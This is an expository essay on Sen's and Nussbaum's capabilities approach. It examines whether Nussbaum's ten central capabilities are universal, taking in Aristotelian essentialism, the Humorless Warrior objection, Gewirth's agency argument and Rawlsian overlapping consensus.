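# Are the Central Human Capabilities Universal Across Cultures?

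## What does the capabilities approach claim?

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be, rather than by what they earn or how satisfied they feel. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998, introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it, centred on a list of ten "central capabilities" that she says every society owes each of its members. The approach has had practical influence, mainly through the United Nations Development Programme, whose Human Development Reports compare countries by health and education as well as income. Nussbaum also claims that the same ten capabilities are the right goals for every country, whatever its religion or culture, which other philosophers have contested on several grounds.

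### Why income and satisfaction mislead

Whether one person counts as better off than another depends largely on what is compared. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, examined the usual standards of comparison and found each insufficient, mostly by considering a disabled person with the same income as everyone else. Sen mentioned only a physical handicap and "the ability to move about", but later writers put this person in a wheelchair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains, she must spend a good part of her money on the wheelchair just to get around, which leaves her less for everything else, and even then she can go only where a wheelchair can go. She can therefore do much less with the same income than her neighbour can.

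Sen aimed this at the political philosopher John Rawls as much as at economists. Rawls had proposed comparing people by their holdings of "primary goods", things any rational person would want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. That measure also omits the disability. Rawls defended leaving such people out by arguing that hard cases can distract our moral perception. Sen answered that needs also differ with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so measuring goods alone misjudges far more than a few hard cases.

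Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, made the same point with an example about food. He imagined two poor men, one of whom earns and eats more but is worse nourished because he has a parasitic disease and a high metabolic rate. Nobody would say that this man has the higher standard of living. These invented cases show that someone can have a higher income but worse living conditions, though not how often this happens. Sen also gave one historical example. Between 1780 and 1820, the death rate in Britain seems to have fallen steadily while the working class grew hardly any richer. Over the next twenty years, workers became slightly richer, but the death rate stopped falling and began to rise.

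The obvious alternative is to look at satisfaction, or what economists call utility. Utilitarians want to maximise total utility, which can leave Sen's disabled person with less than others. Suppose two people share 100 units of income, utility rises with the square root of income, and the disabled person gets half as much utility as the other from the same amount. Total utility is then highest when she gets 20 units and the other person gets 80, because she is worse at turning money into satisfaction. A rule that equalised total satisfaction would treat her better, but only if she was unhappy. If she has a cheerful temperament, or expects a reward in the afterlife, she may be as content as anyone, and the rule would then give her no claim to help. Most people would think that she still has one. Sen concluded that her claim must rest on her inability to move about, which measures of goods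 and satisfaction both miss.

Such contentment can also come from adaptive preferences, which are shaped by deprivation or subordination, so that a person wants little because little was available. Sen described someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot, and asked whether we could believe that he was doing well. He wrote that people without hope bring their "desires in line with feasibilities". He accepted that happiness matters, but denied that it is the only thing that does or that it allows a fair comparison between the downtrodden and the comfortable. Nussbaum applies the idea of adaptive preferences above all to women who have adjusted to second-class status, though some feminist critics distrust such claims when outsiders make them.

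### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

Sen bases his own proposal on functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not they take it up.

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, distinguished functionings from capabilities with the example of Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. Gandhi was starving like a famine victim, but unlike the victim, he could have eaten. They had the same functioning but very different capabilities, and anyone who recorded only the state of their bodies would miss the difference.

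The word "real" in the definition excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. A woman may have the legal right to vote but be unable to use it because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport, or because she risks violence if she leaves the house. A capability is also more than a skill. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) distinguishes "internal" capabilities, a person's trained abilities, from "combined" capabilities, which are those abilities plus the political, social and economic conditions for using them. A country may educate its citizens well enough to argue about politics and then punish them for doing so. Those citizens have the internal capability but lack the combined one, which is the kind Nussbaum wants societies to secure.

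Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine how far a person can turn resources into functionings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of a bicycle, which is a resource. Whether it gives its owner the capability of getting around depends on her body, the state of the roads and whether local custom allows her to ride. If she can cycle, walk or take the bus, all of these options belong to her capability, and the one she chooses is her functioning.

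Some conversion factors are cultural. Nussbaum points out that in a country that traditionally discourages women from studying, it usually costs more to teach a woman to read than to teach a man. Sen took another example from Adam Smith, who observed in the eighteenth century that the clothes a person needs to "appear in public without shame" depend on what everyone else wears. The same capability can therefore require different goods in a rich society than in a poor one. This means a person can hold that certain capabilities matter everywhere without holding that everyone needs the same things.

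Both writers want governments to promote capabilities and let each person choose which functionings to pursue. The state should ensure that people can eat, vote and worship, but leave them free to fast or to choose not to vote or worship. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, accepting compulsory schooling because they need it to have the capabilities as adults.

### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

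The concept of a capability does not determine which capabilities matter most. Some capabilities are harmful, such as being able to pollute a river, and others are trivial, such as being able to whistle a tune while standing on one's head. In 1979 Sen named a few "basic" capabilities, including moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. He added that any application of the idea would be "rather culture-dependent", especially in the weight given to each capability.

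Nussbaum starts from human dignity and asks what a life worthy of that dignity requires. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she answers with a list of ten central capabilities. She calls the list open to revision, though she reprinted it almost unchanged in 2011.

| Central capability | What each person should be able to do or be |
|---|---|
| 1. Life | Live a life of normal length instead of dying early |
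| 2. Bodily health | Enjoy good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter |
| 3. Bodily integrity | Move about freely; be safe from assault, including sexual and domestic violence; have opportunities for sexual satisfaction and a choice about having children |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | Think, imagine and reason with the help of an adequate education; create and enjoy works of one's own choice; speak and worship freely; have pleasure and avoid useless pain |
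| 5. Emotions | Love, grieve, and feel longing, gratitude and justified anger, without fear and anxiety blighting one's emotional growth |
| 6. Practical reason | Form one's own idea of what is good and reflect critically on the plan of one's life |
| 7. Affiliation | Live with other people and care about them; have self-respect and equal standing, free of discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, caste or religion |
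| 8. Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world |
| 9. Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| 10. Control over one's environment | Political: take an effective part in political choices. Material: hold property and seek work on equal terms with others, and be free from unwarranted searches |

Some items, like nourishment, resemble the needs that any aid agency would name. Governments and religions openly disagree about others, such as equal property rights or protection from discrimination based on sexual orientation.

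Nussbaum regards all ten as entitlements that each person can claim individually as a matter of justice. A family or nation's good average therefore does not make up for members who do badly. Each capability has a threshold, the minimum level that justice requires for each person, and a society that leaves any citizen below it is not fully just, however rich it is. Each nation sets the exact level within certain limits. Nussbaum takes no general position on inequality above the threshold, but she thinks that some entitlements must be equal. For example, giving women half as many votes as men would insult them even if half were, in some sense, enough.

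She also says that a government may not trade one capability for another. It may have to attend to some of them first, but it cannot make up for a shortfall in one with money or a surplus of something else. Citizens whose government violates their religious freedom have a complaint against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and safe. This looks too strict for poor countries, where parents may keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to eat. Nussbaum calls such conflicts tragic, because whatever the parents choose, someone suffers a wrong. She thinks a government should respond by changing the circumstances that force the choice. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and by her account this nearly ended illiteracy there. One success does not prove that every conflict can be resolved,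 and she says only that they usually can be if the thresholds are reasonable.

Sen and Nussbaum differ mainly in what they use the idea of capabilities for. Sen uses it to compare how well people live, and lets public discussion decide which capabilities count for a given purpose. Nussbaum uses it to set out the minimum that justice requires, which she thinks can't be done without a definite list.

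Nussbaum's list has to win the support of people who disagree about almost everything else, and she borrows two terms from Rawls to explain how it could. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious or philosophical view of what life as a whole is for, such as Roman Catholicism or a secular philosophy that makes personal autonomy the highest good. An overlapping consensus is agreement on political principles among people who support them from within different comprehensive doctrines. Nussbaum offers the list as a "module" that believers and unbelievers can each attach to their own view of life, and she expects they can come to agree on it this way.

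### Three senses of "universal"

Such a list can be universal in three senses. It is universal in scope if it applies to everyone, in justification if there are good reasons for it that hold everywhere, and in acceptance if people everywhere agree to it, or would. Each claim needs its own kind of support. A survey in which people from many countries name the same goods is evidence of acceptance, but it doesn't show that the list is justified, because the respondents could all be wrong or have adapted their wants to what they have. An argument from human dignity may be sound and still persuade hardly anyone.

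Nussbaum distinguishes whether a claim is justified from whether people accept it. She writes that statements about justice "may be justified long before they are widely accepted", and she has in mind the early feminists, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Sen ties justification more closely to acceptance. For him, the standing of an ethical claim depends on whether it would survive open and informed discussion, including with people in other countries. But he too looks beyond current acceptance. He asks what people would accept if they could argue freely, and he gives no weight to their silence under a government that forbids debate.

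A wife's right to refuse sex with her husband shows that universal scope, acceptance and justification can occur separately. The right falls under bodily integrity on Nussbaum's list and covers every married woman in the world, but for centuries almost nobody recognised it. Even in 2003, by Nussbaum's count, about half of the American states did not treat forced sex within marriage as genuine rape, and many countries had no law against it. Yet her reasons for the right, which concern women's health and their equality as citizens and workers, were no weaker when few people would have listened to them. Over the same centuries, most societies accepted that a husband was entitled to sex whether or not his wife agreed, so that rule came much closer to universal acceptance than her right did, although it had no good justification anywhere.

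## Can a list be drawn from what all human lives share?

Nussbaum first turned to Aristotle's ethics for reasons that hold everywhere. In the 1980s several philosophers, including Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, returned to his idea that ethics should start from virtues such as courage and generosity instead of general rules. They tended to link this approach to relativism, since societies admire different virtues. Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, replied that Aristotle saw no such link. He defended one account of the good human life and used it to criticise the customs of his own city and others. Nussbaum wanted a similar basis for criticising slavery, religious intolerance and the subordination of women.

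### One question with rival answers

On Nussbaum's reading, Aristotle began his account of each virtue with a sphere of experience that nearly every human life includes, such as facing death or sharing out scarce goods, and asked what it is to choose well there. Greek often had no word for the answer, so he had to make one up. He would hardly have needed to do that if he had only been recording what Greeks admired.

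This gives each virtue a "thin" definition as the reliable disposition to act well in its sphere, whatever that involves. Courage, thinly defined, is the disposition to respond well to serious danger. A "thick" definition says what acting well involves, and cultures disagree about that. The table shows five of Aristotle's spheres, with rival answers that Nussbaum mentions.

| Sphere of experience | Aristotle's name for the virtue | Rival accounts of acting well |
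|---|---|---|
| Fear of serious harm, especially death | Courage | Brandishing swords; a more inward and civic attitude to death |
| Bodily appetites | Moderation | Plato's asceticism; Aristotle's less severe view |
| Distribution of limited resources | Justice | Older customs; the fairer rules that Aristotle thought had replaced them |
| Slights and injuries | Mildness of temper | Quick anger, as Greek ideals of manliness required; limited, controlled anger |
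| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | Greek pride; Christian humility |

Nussbaum compares virtues with thunder to explain how the answers can be rivals. People name the noise they hear in the clouds before anyone knows what it is. "Thunder" then refers to that noise, so someone who attributes it to Zeus and someone who gives the scientific explanation disagree about the same thing, and one of them is wrong. A proud Greek and a humble Christian likewise disagree about how people should regard their own worth. No society can avoid such questions, because everyone behaves in some way towards death, food, property and other people, and does so well or badly.

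The names of virtues can bias the inquiry. "Greatness of soul" seems to exclude humility from the start, and Nussbaum admits that a more neutral term would be better. She adds that the Greek word changed meaning as the Stoics and then Christian writers adopted it, so people carried on a single debate about human worth across several centuries.

If cultures are answering the same questions, some answers can be better than others, and a society can improve its own answers. Aristotle noted that Greeks used to buy their wives from one another, and that a law in the city of Cyme convicted a man of murder if enough of his accuser's relatives testified against him. He called such customs stupid and wrote that people in general seek the good, not the way of their ancestors.

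### Three objections

Even if every society faces the same question, there may not be one right answer. Nussbaum concedes that the comparison with thunder is weak here. People who hear thunder share the thing they want to explain, whereas people who face death share only the situation that calls for courage, and it does not follow that the same response is right for all of them.

She therefore allows that debate may leave a few acceptable accounts of a virtue, and that each may take many local forms. English friends follow different customs when they visit one another than ancient Athenians did, but friends in both places can wish each other well and enjoy each other's company. She also thinks a decision that depends on local facts can be right for anyone facing those facts. When a navigator correctly adjusts to the weather, for example, the same decision would be correct for anyone in that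 weather.

Because the method allows so much variety, it mostly serves to eliminate bad answers. This is easy for the law of Cyme, which nobody defends. Nussbaum also writes that ruling out views of human worth based on original sin would be an achievement of enormous significance. But many Christians hold such views, and she does not explain how the debate would change their minds, so the method is least helpful on the most disputed questions.

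A deeper objection is that people in different cultures do not share the experiences. What people fear in death depends on what they think death is. The Epicureans, a later Greek school, argued that even appetites are partly learned: people who are taught that a proper meal includes meat come to crave it. The Stoics went further, claiming that babies learn to regard pain as bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry. The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the ancient Greeks, unlike modern Westerners, attached little moral importance to whether a man's sexual partner was male or female, and more to who was active and who was passive.

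Nussbaum regards this as the most serious threat to her position. She grants that there is no "innocent eye" that sees the world without interpreting it, but she denies that every interpretation is therefore as good as any other. She also thinks relativists underestimate how much cultures overlap. Modern audiences find much that is strange in Sophocles' *Antigone* but still care what happens to its characters. People from different continents can discuss hunger as a common problem. Few societies are now isolated, and a traditional society that meets a new technology usually asks whether it would solve a problem it already has.

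She then names eight areas in which human lives overlap: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, cognitive capability, practical reason, early infant development, affiliation, and humour. Several of them are almost the same as items on the list of ten central capabilities. The evidence for them is uneven, and is much stronger for food than for humour. For the body, she cites the finding that people of different ethnic groups metabolise nutrients in the same way, so their dietary needs cannot differ much. This also helps with adaptive preferences, because a woman who has learned to want little food still needs as much as before. For infancy, Nussbaum relies on the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Melanie Klein, and on an anecdote in which Klein persuaded an anthropologist that a puzzling event was a form of mourning. She describes herself as "somewhat boldly" asserting that humour is part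 of any fully human life.

Nussbaum's later work on sexuality shows how she combines cultural difference with common experience. Ball's *Martha Nussbaum, Essentialism, and Human Sexuality* describes her testimony in the 1993 trial over a Colorado constitutional amendment that denied gay people protection from discrimination. Conservative philosophers had told the court that the Greek tradition supported such a law. Nussbaum disputed this, and later argued that the Greeks did not usually classify people by the sex of their partners. She also pointed out that Plato's *Symposium* mentions people with a lasting preference for their own sex. So the desire is shared across cultures even though the modern categories for it are local. This difference also gave her a reason to criticise her own culture, because it showed that what Americans took to be natural was only one way of arranging things.

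This kind of criticism works only if people are willing to rethink their customs. *The Virtue of Nussbaum's Essentialism* (1998), a sympathetic defence, argues that Nussbaum's method suits criticism from within traditional societies but that she needs to explain better why cultures are open to such criticism.

People might also be better off without some of the experiences they share. Aristotle objected to abolishing private property partly because nobody would then have anything of their own to give away. Karl Marx would have answered that this kind of generosity only compensates for a bad economic system. He thought the same of justice as his contemporaries understood it, and expected communism to make both unnecessary. So a list based on present experience could lead people to regard conditions they could change as permanent.

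Nussbaum responds by asking which features a life could lose and still be human. She thinks it could not lose mortality, dependence on food and on other people, thought, practical reasoning or sociability. She accepts that it could lose private property, so she leaves open whether the virtues connected with property belong on the list. She is more sceptical about the rest of Marx's claim, because he never described life under communism in enough detail to show whether justice and courage would be superfluous there. She also suspects that abolishing property would bring new losses, such as the freedom to be generous. But if some human lives could do without property, then the ability to hold property, which is on the list of capabilities, needs a justification other than shared human experience.

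### From shared experiences to a list of capabilities

An account of the virtues concerns how a person should act, and does not settle what governments owe their citizens. Nussbaum (1988), in *Nature, Function, and Capability*, connected the two through Aristotle's *Politics*. On one view she finds there, political planning should give each person the conditions to choose and live a good human life, by developing abilities that people already have in a less developed form. A government cannot plan for this without some idea of what a good life contains. She argued that Rawls's list of primary goods was too thin for this purpose. It treats wealth as something people always want more of, whereas for Aristotle wealth is a tool, and too much can get in the way of living well.

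Nussbaum developed the fuller account in papers of 1990 and 1992. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, quotes her description of it as a "thick vague conception of the good". It is thick because it covers many parts of life, and vague because it leaves societies to fill in the details. To decide what belongs in it, she turned to the myths and stories in which people of many times and places have compared themselves with animals and gods. She asked which changes a being could go through and still be human, and what must be present before we recognise a life as human.

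Nussbaum argued that we would not count immortal beings as human, even if they resembled us as the Greek gods do, because they would live so differently. She said the same of beings who did not care whether they lived, and used both cases to support the capability of life. She also imagined creatures who treated animals exactly like stones, to support concern for other species, and a whole society that could not laugh, to support play. She thought we would find such a society strange and frightening.

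Nussbaum asks whether a capacity matters so much that we would not regard a life without it as properly human, which is a question about value rather than biology. A biologist could classify an animal as human by its anatomy or ancestry even if it never laughed or made a plan. As Ball explains, Nussbaum answers her question by interpreting human practices and experiences, not by citing physiological or psychological facts that are independent of ethical judgement. Her account therefore does not depend on the fixed species that Aristotle believed in and Darwin disproved. The word "essentialism" in the title of the 1992 paper may have suggested otherwise, and when another journal published the paper a year later, the title had "universalism" instead.

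If the list rests on judgements of value, someone may reject them. Nussbaum answers with what she calls a self-validating argument. Her example is Aristotle's claim that humans are political animals, who cannot live well alone. Suppose a critic holds that the best life is solitary. The critic can try to persuade everyone else that their idea of being human is wrong, or that their other beliefs and aims should lead them to revise it. If this fails, she can give in, or declare that her idea of herself differs from theirs and live accordingly. But by arguing with other people at all, she has shown that she cares what they think. The critic can still hold out, but Nussbaum expects her to find the sacrifice too great.

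Someone who argues for a life without reasoning is in a similar position, because arguing is a form of reasoning. The argument works well in these two cases because a debate requires both reasoning and other people. But a critic can deny the importance of laughing, owning property or caring about animals without contradicting herself, because a debate requires none of them.

### The Humorless Warrior

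Critics of Nussbaum have tested her method on an imaginary man they call the Humorless Warrior. He never jokes, hardly ever laughs, and has no patience for settling disputes peacefully, preferring to fight. He is otherwise normal, and nobody would doubt that he is human. Yet Nussbaum's list includes laughter and play, which he can do without, and leaves out fighting, which is important to him. If the list consists of what makes a life human, these choices need an explanation.

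Nussbaum answers the objection about fighting by saying that only abilities which have passed an ethical evaluation give rise to moral claims, and that the capacity for cruelty is not one of them. The critics reply that the inquiry into what is human was supposed to be this ethical evaluation. If a further judgement removes cruelty from the list, people's entitlements depend on that judgement, and she has not said what it is based on. Students raised much the same difficulty in a class described in Pomona College's *Aristotelian Essentialism Notes for October 28*. They also objected to treating sexual desire as an essential feature, since plenty of people lack it and are no less human.

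Degerman (2014), in *Essentialist capabilities versus humorless warriors*, defends Nussbaum by arguing that she can exclude some fringe capabilities because they conflict with the assumption that human beings are fundamentally social and reasonable. This partly explains why aggression is not on the list. But a warrior who is loyal to his comrades and plans his attacks carefully is social and reasonable in the ordinary sense. The assumption excludes him only if "reasonable" means something like "willing to treat others fairly", which is already a moral standard.

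The Warrior's lack of humour is a weaker objection, at least at first. Nussbaum claimed that a whole society without laughter would hardly seem human to us, and one serious man among people who laugh does not refute this. She can also reply that the state only offers him opportunities to play, which he is free to ignore. The critics answer that he will still have to pay taxes for them, and that as a child he would have had to go through training to develop his sense of humour. He is entitled to a reason for this. It may be a good reason to provide for play that most people enjoy laughing, but this does not show that everyone has a claim to it as a matter of justice.

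Katzer finds a related problem with the political items. A slave in ancient Rome had no say in government but was obviously human. If the test is whether we can recognise a life as human, the threshold for each capability will be little more than survival, far below the equal liberties and political rights that Nussbaum wants. Stories and myths set a higher standard, but often an unequal one. The Roman historian Livy reports a fable that compares society to a body in which each part has its proper place, and for centuries people used such comparisons to justify inequality. Friedrich Nietzsche went further and admired the "sovereign individual" who has mastery over weaker people. Anyone who wants stories to support equal rights must therefore select them by some other standard.

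### Gewirth's argument from agency

The critics who invented the Warrior think that a better standard is available in the work of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who published his main argument in 1978. Gewirth started from agency, the ability to act voluntarily and for a purpose, instead of from humanity. He tried to show that every agent must accept certain rights or else contradict herself. The argument has six steps, each from the agent's own point of view:

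1. I act for some purpose, so I must regard that purpose as good. It need not be morally good or even good for me in the long run. If I set out to watch every episode of a television series, I treat watching them as worth doing.
2. I must then also regard whatever I need for that purpose as good.
3. Some things are necessary for nearly any purpose, such as being alive. Gewirth grouped these under freedom and well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as good whatever I happen to want.
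4. Other people could take them from me, so I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. To hold this is to claim a right to freedom and well-being. If I denied that I had the right, I would be accepting that others may interfere, which I have just rejected.
6. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

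Gewirth concluded that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being, and he called this principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. He claimed only that no agent can consistently reject it, not that he had discovered a moral fact that exists independently of agents.

If the argument succeeds, its justification holds in every culture, whatever people's stories or beliefs about human nature, because people everywhere act for purposes. It also implies that the Warrior has no right to attack others, because his attacks violate their freedom and well-being, and that nobody owes him opportunities for humour, because he can act without it. Gewirth's principle also helps to rank conflicting claims. Life and health come first because nobody can act without them. What a person needs to keep or extend her present abilities carries less weight. Nussbaum refuses to rank the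 ten capabilities in this way.

Philosophers have disputed every step of the argument, but the fifth is especially doubtful. A fugitive needs the police not to catch him, since prison would put an end to most of his plans. He may badly want them to leave him alone and still admit that he has no right to it. Gewirth would say that the fugitive contradicts himself, because he both demands that the police keep away and allows that they may come. But the fugitive can reply that he was only expressing what his own plans require, which gives the police no reason to do anything. To rule out this reply, Gewirth has to assume that an agent's demand for what she needs is already a claim on other people, and that assumption contains much of what he set out to prove.

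Newborn babies cannot yet act for purposes in Gewirth's sense, so he needs a further argument to protect them, whereas Nussbaum's account includes infancy from the start. Basing the list on Gewirth's argument would also make it shorter. The critics suggest that Nussbaum could keep only the capabilities a person needs for practical reason, and accept that humour, sex and relations with other species would drop out. Affiliation would lose the special place she gives it, because Gewirth's rights start from what a single agent needs in order to act.

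Nussbaum wrote in 2000 that arguments showing that an opponent contradicts herself could sometimes persuade people, but that she did not rely on them. By then she had already begun to present the list as something that people with different views of the good life could all accept.

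## Can people of different faiths and cultures agree on the list?

In the later 1990s, Nussbaum changed how she defended the list. In earlier papers, she drew an account of the good human life from Aristotle and argued that governments should make that life possible. Someone who believes the best life is one of obedience to God may reject this account and resent a government that acts on it. Nussbaum came to think that this complaint would be fair.

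Rawls persuaded Nussbaum of this. His *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the fact that people who are free to think for themselves go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He thought that honest, intelligent people could reach different answers because questions of value are hard, and he called the sources of such disagreement the "burdens of judgment". Nussbaum explains in *Una revisión de “Liberalismo político” de Rawls* (2014), the Spanish version of a 2011 essay, that given such disagreement, a state that builds its principles on one doctrine fails to respect the citizens who reasonably hold another. Political liberalism is the view that a society should justify its political principles without relying on any one comprehensive doctrine. Comprehensive liberalism instead bases politics on a liberal ideal for the whole of life, such as John Stuart Mill's ideal of the person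 who thinks and chooses for herself.

The change forced Nussbaum to give up some of her earlier ambitions. She could no longer ask a government to act on Aristotle's view of what life is for, or on any theory of human nature that religions dispute. Sławiński (2017), in *Liberalizm Marthy C. Nussbaum*, reports her saying that she borrows ideas from Aristotle and Marx without the rest of their philosophy, much as Rawls borrowed from Kant. In 1987 she had also hoped that debate would rule out views of human worth based on original sin. A political liberal may still argue against such views, but she can't make their falsehood a premise of the constitution.

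Nussbaum bases her political argument on the moral ideas of human dignity and the equal worth of persons. She thinks that people can accept these ideas without agreeing on where dignity comes from.

### A module for different doctrines

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, in which two religious groups tolerate each other only because neither can win. Either may start fighting again once it grows stronger. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the shared principles for their own sake and would keep supporting them if it came to power, which Rawls called stability "for the right reasons".

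The "module" that Nussbaum borrowed from Rawls has to be free-standing, meaning that the public argument for it uses only ideas that people with different doctrines can all accept. Each person may then add deeper reasons of her own. Nussbaum (2007) argues in *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism* that the consensus includes this argument as well as the principles, so a citizen who accepts the list but dismisses the idea of human dignity has not fully joined it.

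People of different faiths and cultures could support bodily health, for example, for different reasons. A Catholic might support it because she believes God made every person in his image and commands people to feed the hungry. A Muslim might say that God has entrusted him with his body, and that Islamic jurists count the protection of life among the purposes of the law. A secular Kantian might argue that people cannot govern their own lives if they are starving. None is likely to convert the others, but all three can support a constitution that guarantees food and medical care.

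Practical reason is harder to agree on, because it includes critical reflection on how to live and entails liberty of conscience. A Kantian accepts it readily, since it is close to the centre of her doctrine. A Catholic can support it on the grounds that God wants people to come to him freely, and a Muslim can cite the Qur'an, which says there is no compulsion in religion. But many classical jurists treated leaving Islam as a crime, and a Muslim who agrees with them would have to change his doctrine to accept practical reason as the list defines it.

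Nussbaum makes agreement easier by asking for capabilities instead of functionings. Her example is the Amish, a Christian group in the United States who think it wrong to take part in politics. She says they endorse every citizen's right to vote, though a law requiring them to vote would violate their faith. General wording also helps, but it can hide a dispute. Bodily health includes "reproductive health". A Kantian may take this to cover abortion, but a Catholic will not.

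### Where agreement fails

Affiliation, the seventh capability, includes protection from discrimination based on sex and sexual orientation. The Kantian accepts this readily. The Muslim may believe that a daughter should inherit half as much as a son, as the Qur'an says, and that the law should enforce this. The Catholic may accept that gay people have equal dignity and deserve protection from violence, but hold that the law may still favor married opposite-sex couples in adoption.

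The distinction between capabilities and functionings, which satisfied the Amish, is much less help here. Someone who disapproves of voting can stay at home, but someone who disapproves of equal treatment can't leave it to others in the same way, because the clause governs how she behaves as an employer, landlord or official. Johnson (2014) similarly argues in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?* that practical reason can require critics to support functionings they think immoral.

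Like Rawls, Nussbaum seeks agreement only among people with reasonable doctrines, so her answer depends on what "reasonable" means. Rawls used the word in two ways. In the ethical sense, reasonable citizens respect one another as equals and are willing to live by fair terms of cooperation. In the theoretical sense, a reasonable doctrine is fairly coherent and well ordered. *Epistemological Pluralism, Cognitive Liberalism & Authentic Choice* (al-Gharbi, 2016) describes how Nussbaum dropped the theoretical requirements, including acceptance of the burdens of judgment, and kept the ethical one. For her, a view is reasonable if it is grounded in equal respect for persons.

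This lets in believers whose doctrines a philosopher would find confused, but the extent of the consensus then depends on what "equal respect" means. The Catholic in the example says that she does respect gay people as equals. If respect requires accepting the whole non-discrimination clause, she is unreasonable and her objection does not count against the consensus. Reasonable people are then guaranteed to agree on the clause, because anyone who rejects it is unreasonable by definition. If respect requires less, she is reasonable but rejects part of the list, so the consensus does not cover all of it.

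More generally, Johnson says Nussbaum can either shorten the list to what all reasonable people would accept or apply it only to those who can accept it in full. She wants to do neither, because she hopes to reform societies whose members reject parts of the list.

Nussbaum can reply that every principle of justice excludes somebody, and that a constitution can ban slavery without the slaveholders' consent. The list also protects dissenters' freedom of speech, worship and political activity, so they can go on arguing against the clause they reject. This is a good defence of excluding their view from the constitution. But in a country where most people share that view, the people she counts as "reasonable" would be a minority, and their agreement would be weak evidence that people of different faiths can agree on the list.

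### Would agreement show that the list is right?

The critics who invented the Humorless Warrior argue that an overlapping consensus cannot justify the list, because people can agree and still be wrong. Rawls used overlapping consensus to explain how a just society could remain stable, and he limited his theory to constitutional democracies. But Nussbaum wants a list that is correct and applies everywhere.

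Nussbaum bases her claim to correctness on another of Rawls's methods, reflective equilibrium. A philosopher starts with the moral judgements she is most confident about, such as that slavery is wrong, and compares them with the main theories of justice. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever seems weaker, until they fit together. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum describes two stages of this work. In 2000 she argued that the capabilities approach fits our considered judgements better than utilitarian theories based on preferences do. In 2006 she compared it with the social contract tradition, in which people of roughly equal power make an agreement that benefits them all. She argued that this assumption fails for disabled people, for animals, and for the citizens of very unequal countries.

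The same critics say that she now has three methods of justification, counting her older self-validating argument, and has not explained how they fit together. An equilibrium is reached within one philosopher's beliefs, with other people contributing only objections, whereas a consensus is reached among citizens. The two can diverge, as they probably would over sexual orientation.

The methods fit together better if we use them to answer separate questions. Reflective equilibrium gives reasons to think the list is correct, and the prospect of a consensus shows that a government could act on it without imposing a single doctrine. Nussbaum needs this division because she holds that a claim may be justified long before most people accept it. She also needs it because she thinks people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same entitlements as everyone else, even though some of them hold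 no comprehensive doctrine and can't join a consensus.

If the list's claim to be correct rests on reflective equilibrium, it matters whose judgements went into it. Johnson questions whether those judgements are representative and points out that people's intuitions conflict. Nussbaum says that people around the world share her intuitions about dignity, but this is a claim about what people accept, so it needs evidence.

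Critics also doubt that political liberalism can work across borders, because Rawls took its values from the public culture of a constitutional democracy, which many countries lack. Nussbaum answers that Western tradition contains many ideas hostile to Rawls's, and that he underestimated the resources of other traditions. She argued in 2015 that the case for political liberalism is even more compelling between nations than within them, since any comprehensive political morality threatens the liberty and equality of those who do not share it. She also noted that a worldwide consensus would require less agreement, since each nation may write its own constitution and specify the capabilities there, whereas citizens of one country must all accept one constitution, as interpreted by their courts. This is a good reason for modesty in international politics, but it does not supply the shared public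 culture on which Rawls relied.

### A comprehensive liberalism in disguise?

Barclay (2003), in *What kind of liberal is Martha Nussbaum?*, argued that Nussbaum had never really become a political liberal. Sławiński sets out Barclay's view in detail: Nussbaum's approach rests on the value of individual choice, which is an ideal of comprehensive liberalism. Barclay pointed out that Rawls originally treated his primary goods only as means to whatever people want, while Nussbaum says that capabilities are valuable in themselves.

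Barclay found further evidence in what Nussbaum says about friendship. Nussbaum argues that governments should leave people free to have friends or not, because a forced friendship is worthless. Barclay agreed, but thought that someone who could have friends and never does still has a poorer life. Barclay argued that Nussbaum should say so too if her list describes a "truly human" life, and thought she doesn't because she values choice above everything else on the list.

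Nussbaum replied in the same journal issue that she protects choice out of respect for people who disagree. A comprehensive liberal tells a believer that a life of obedience is a lesser life, which Nussbaum regards as insulting if the believer already treats fellow citizens with respect. A politically liberal state takes no position on whether such a life is lesser. She added that Rawls later tied primary goods to a political conception of the person, as someone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of the good. This change brings primary goods much closer to capabilities.

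In practice the two positions may differ less than this suggests. Barclay noted that many comprehensive liberals would also let an adult choose a life of obedience, so both kinds of liberal would let a nun stay in her convent. They would differ over what the government may say about her choice. But the item on practical reason supports Barclay's view, because a community that teaches its children never to question their elders can't accept it without changing. Nussbaum may argue for the item without appealing to the ideal of autonomy, but it would affect such a community in much the same way as if she had.

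Johnson thinks that Nussbaum should accept the label. He finds her attempts to reinterpret critics' traditions as supporting the list dangerously paternalistic. He argues that it would be more honest to say that people are entitled to the capabilities whether or not everyone endorses them, and then to introduce them with tact and patience. Nussbaum would then not need to define dissenters as unreasonable. But a government would openly rule by principles that some respectful citizens reject, which is what she adopted political liberalism to avoid.

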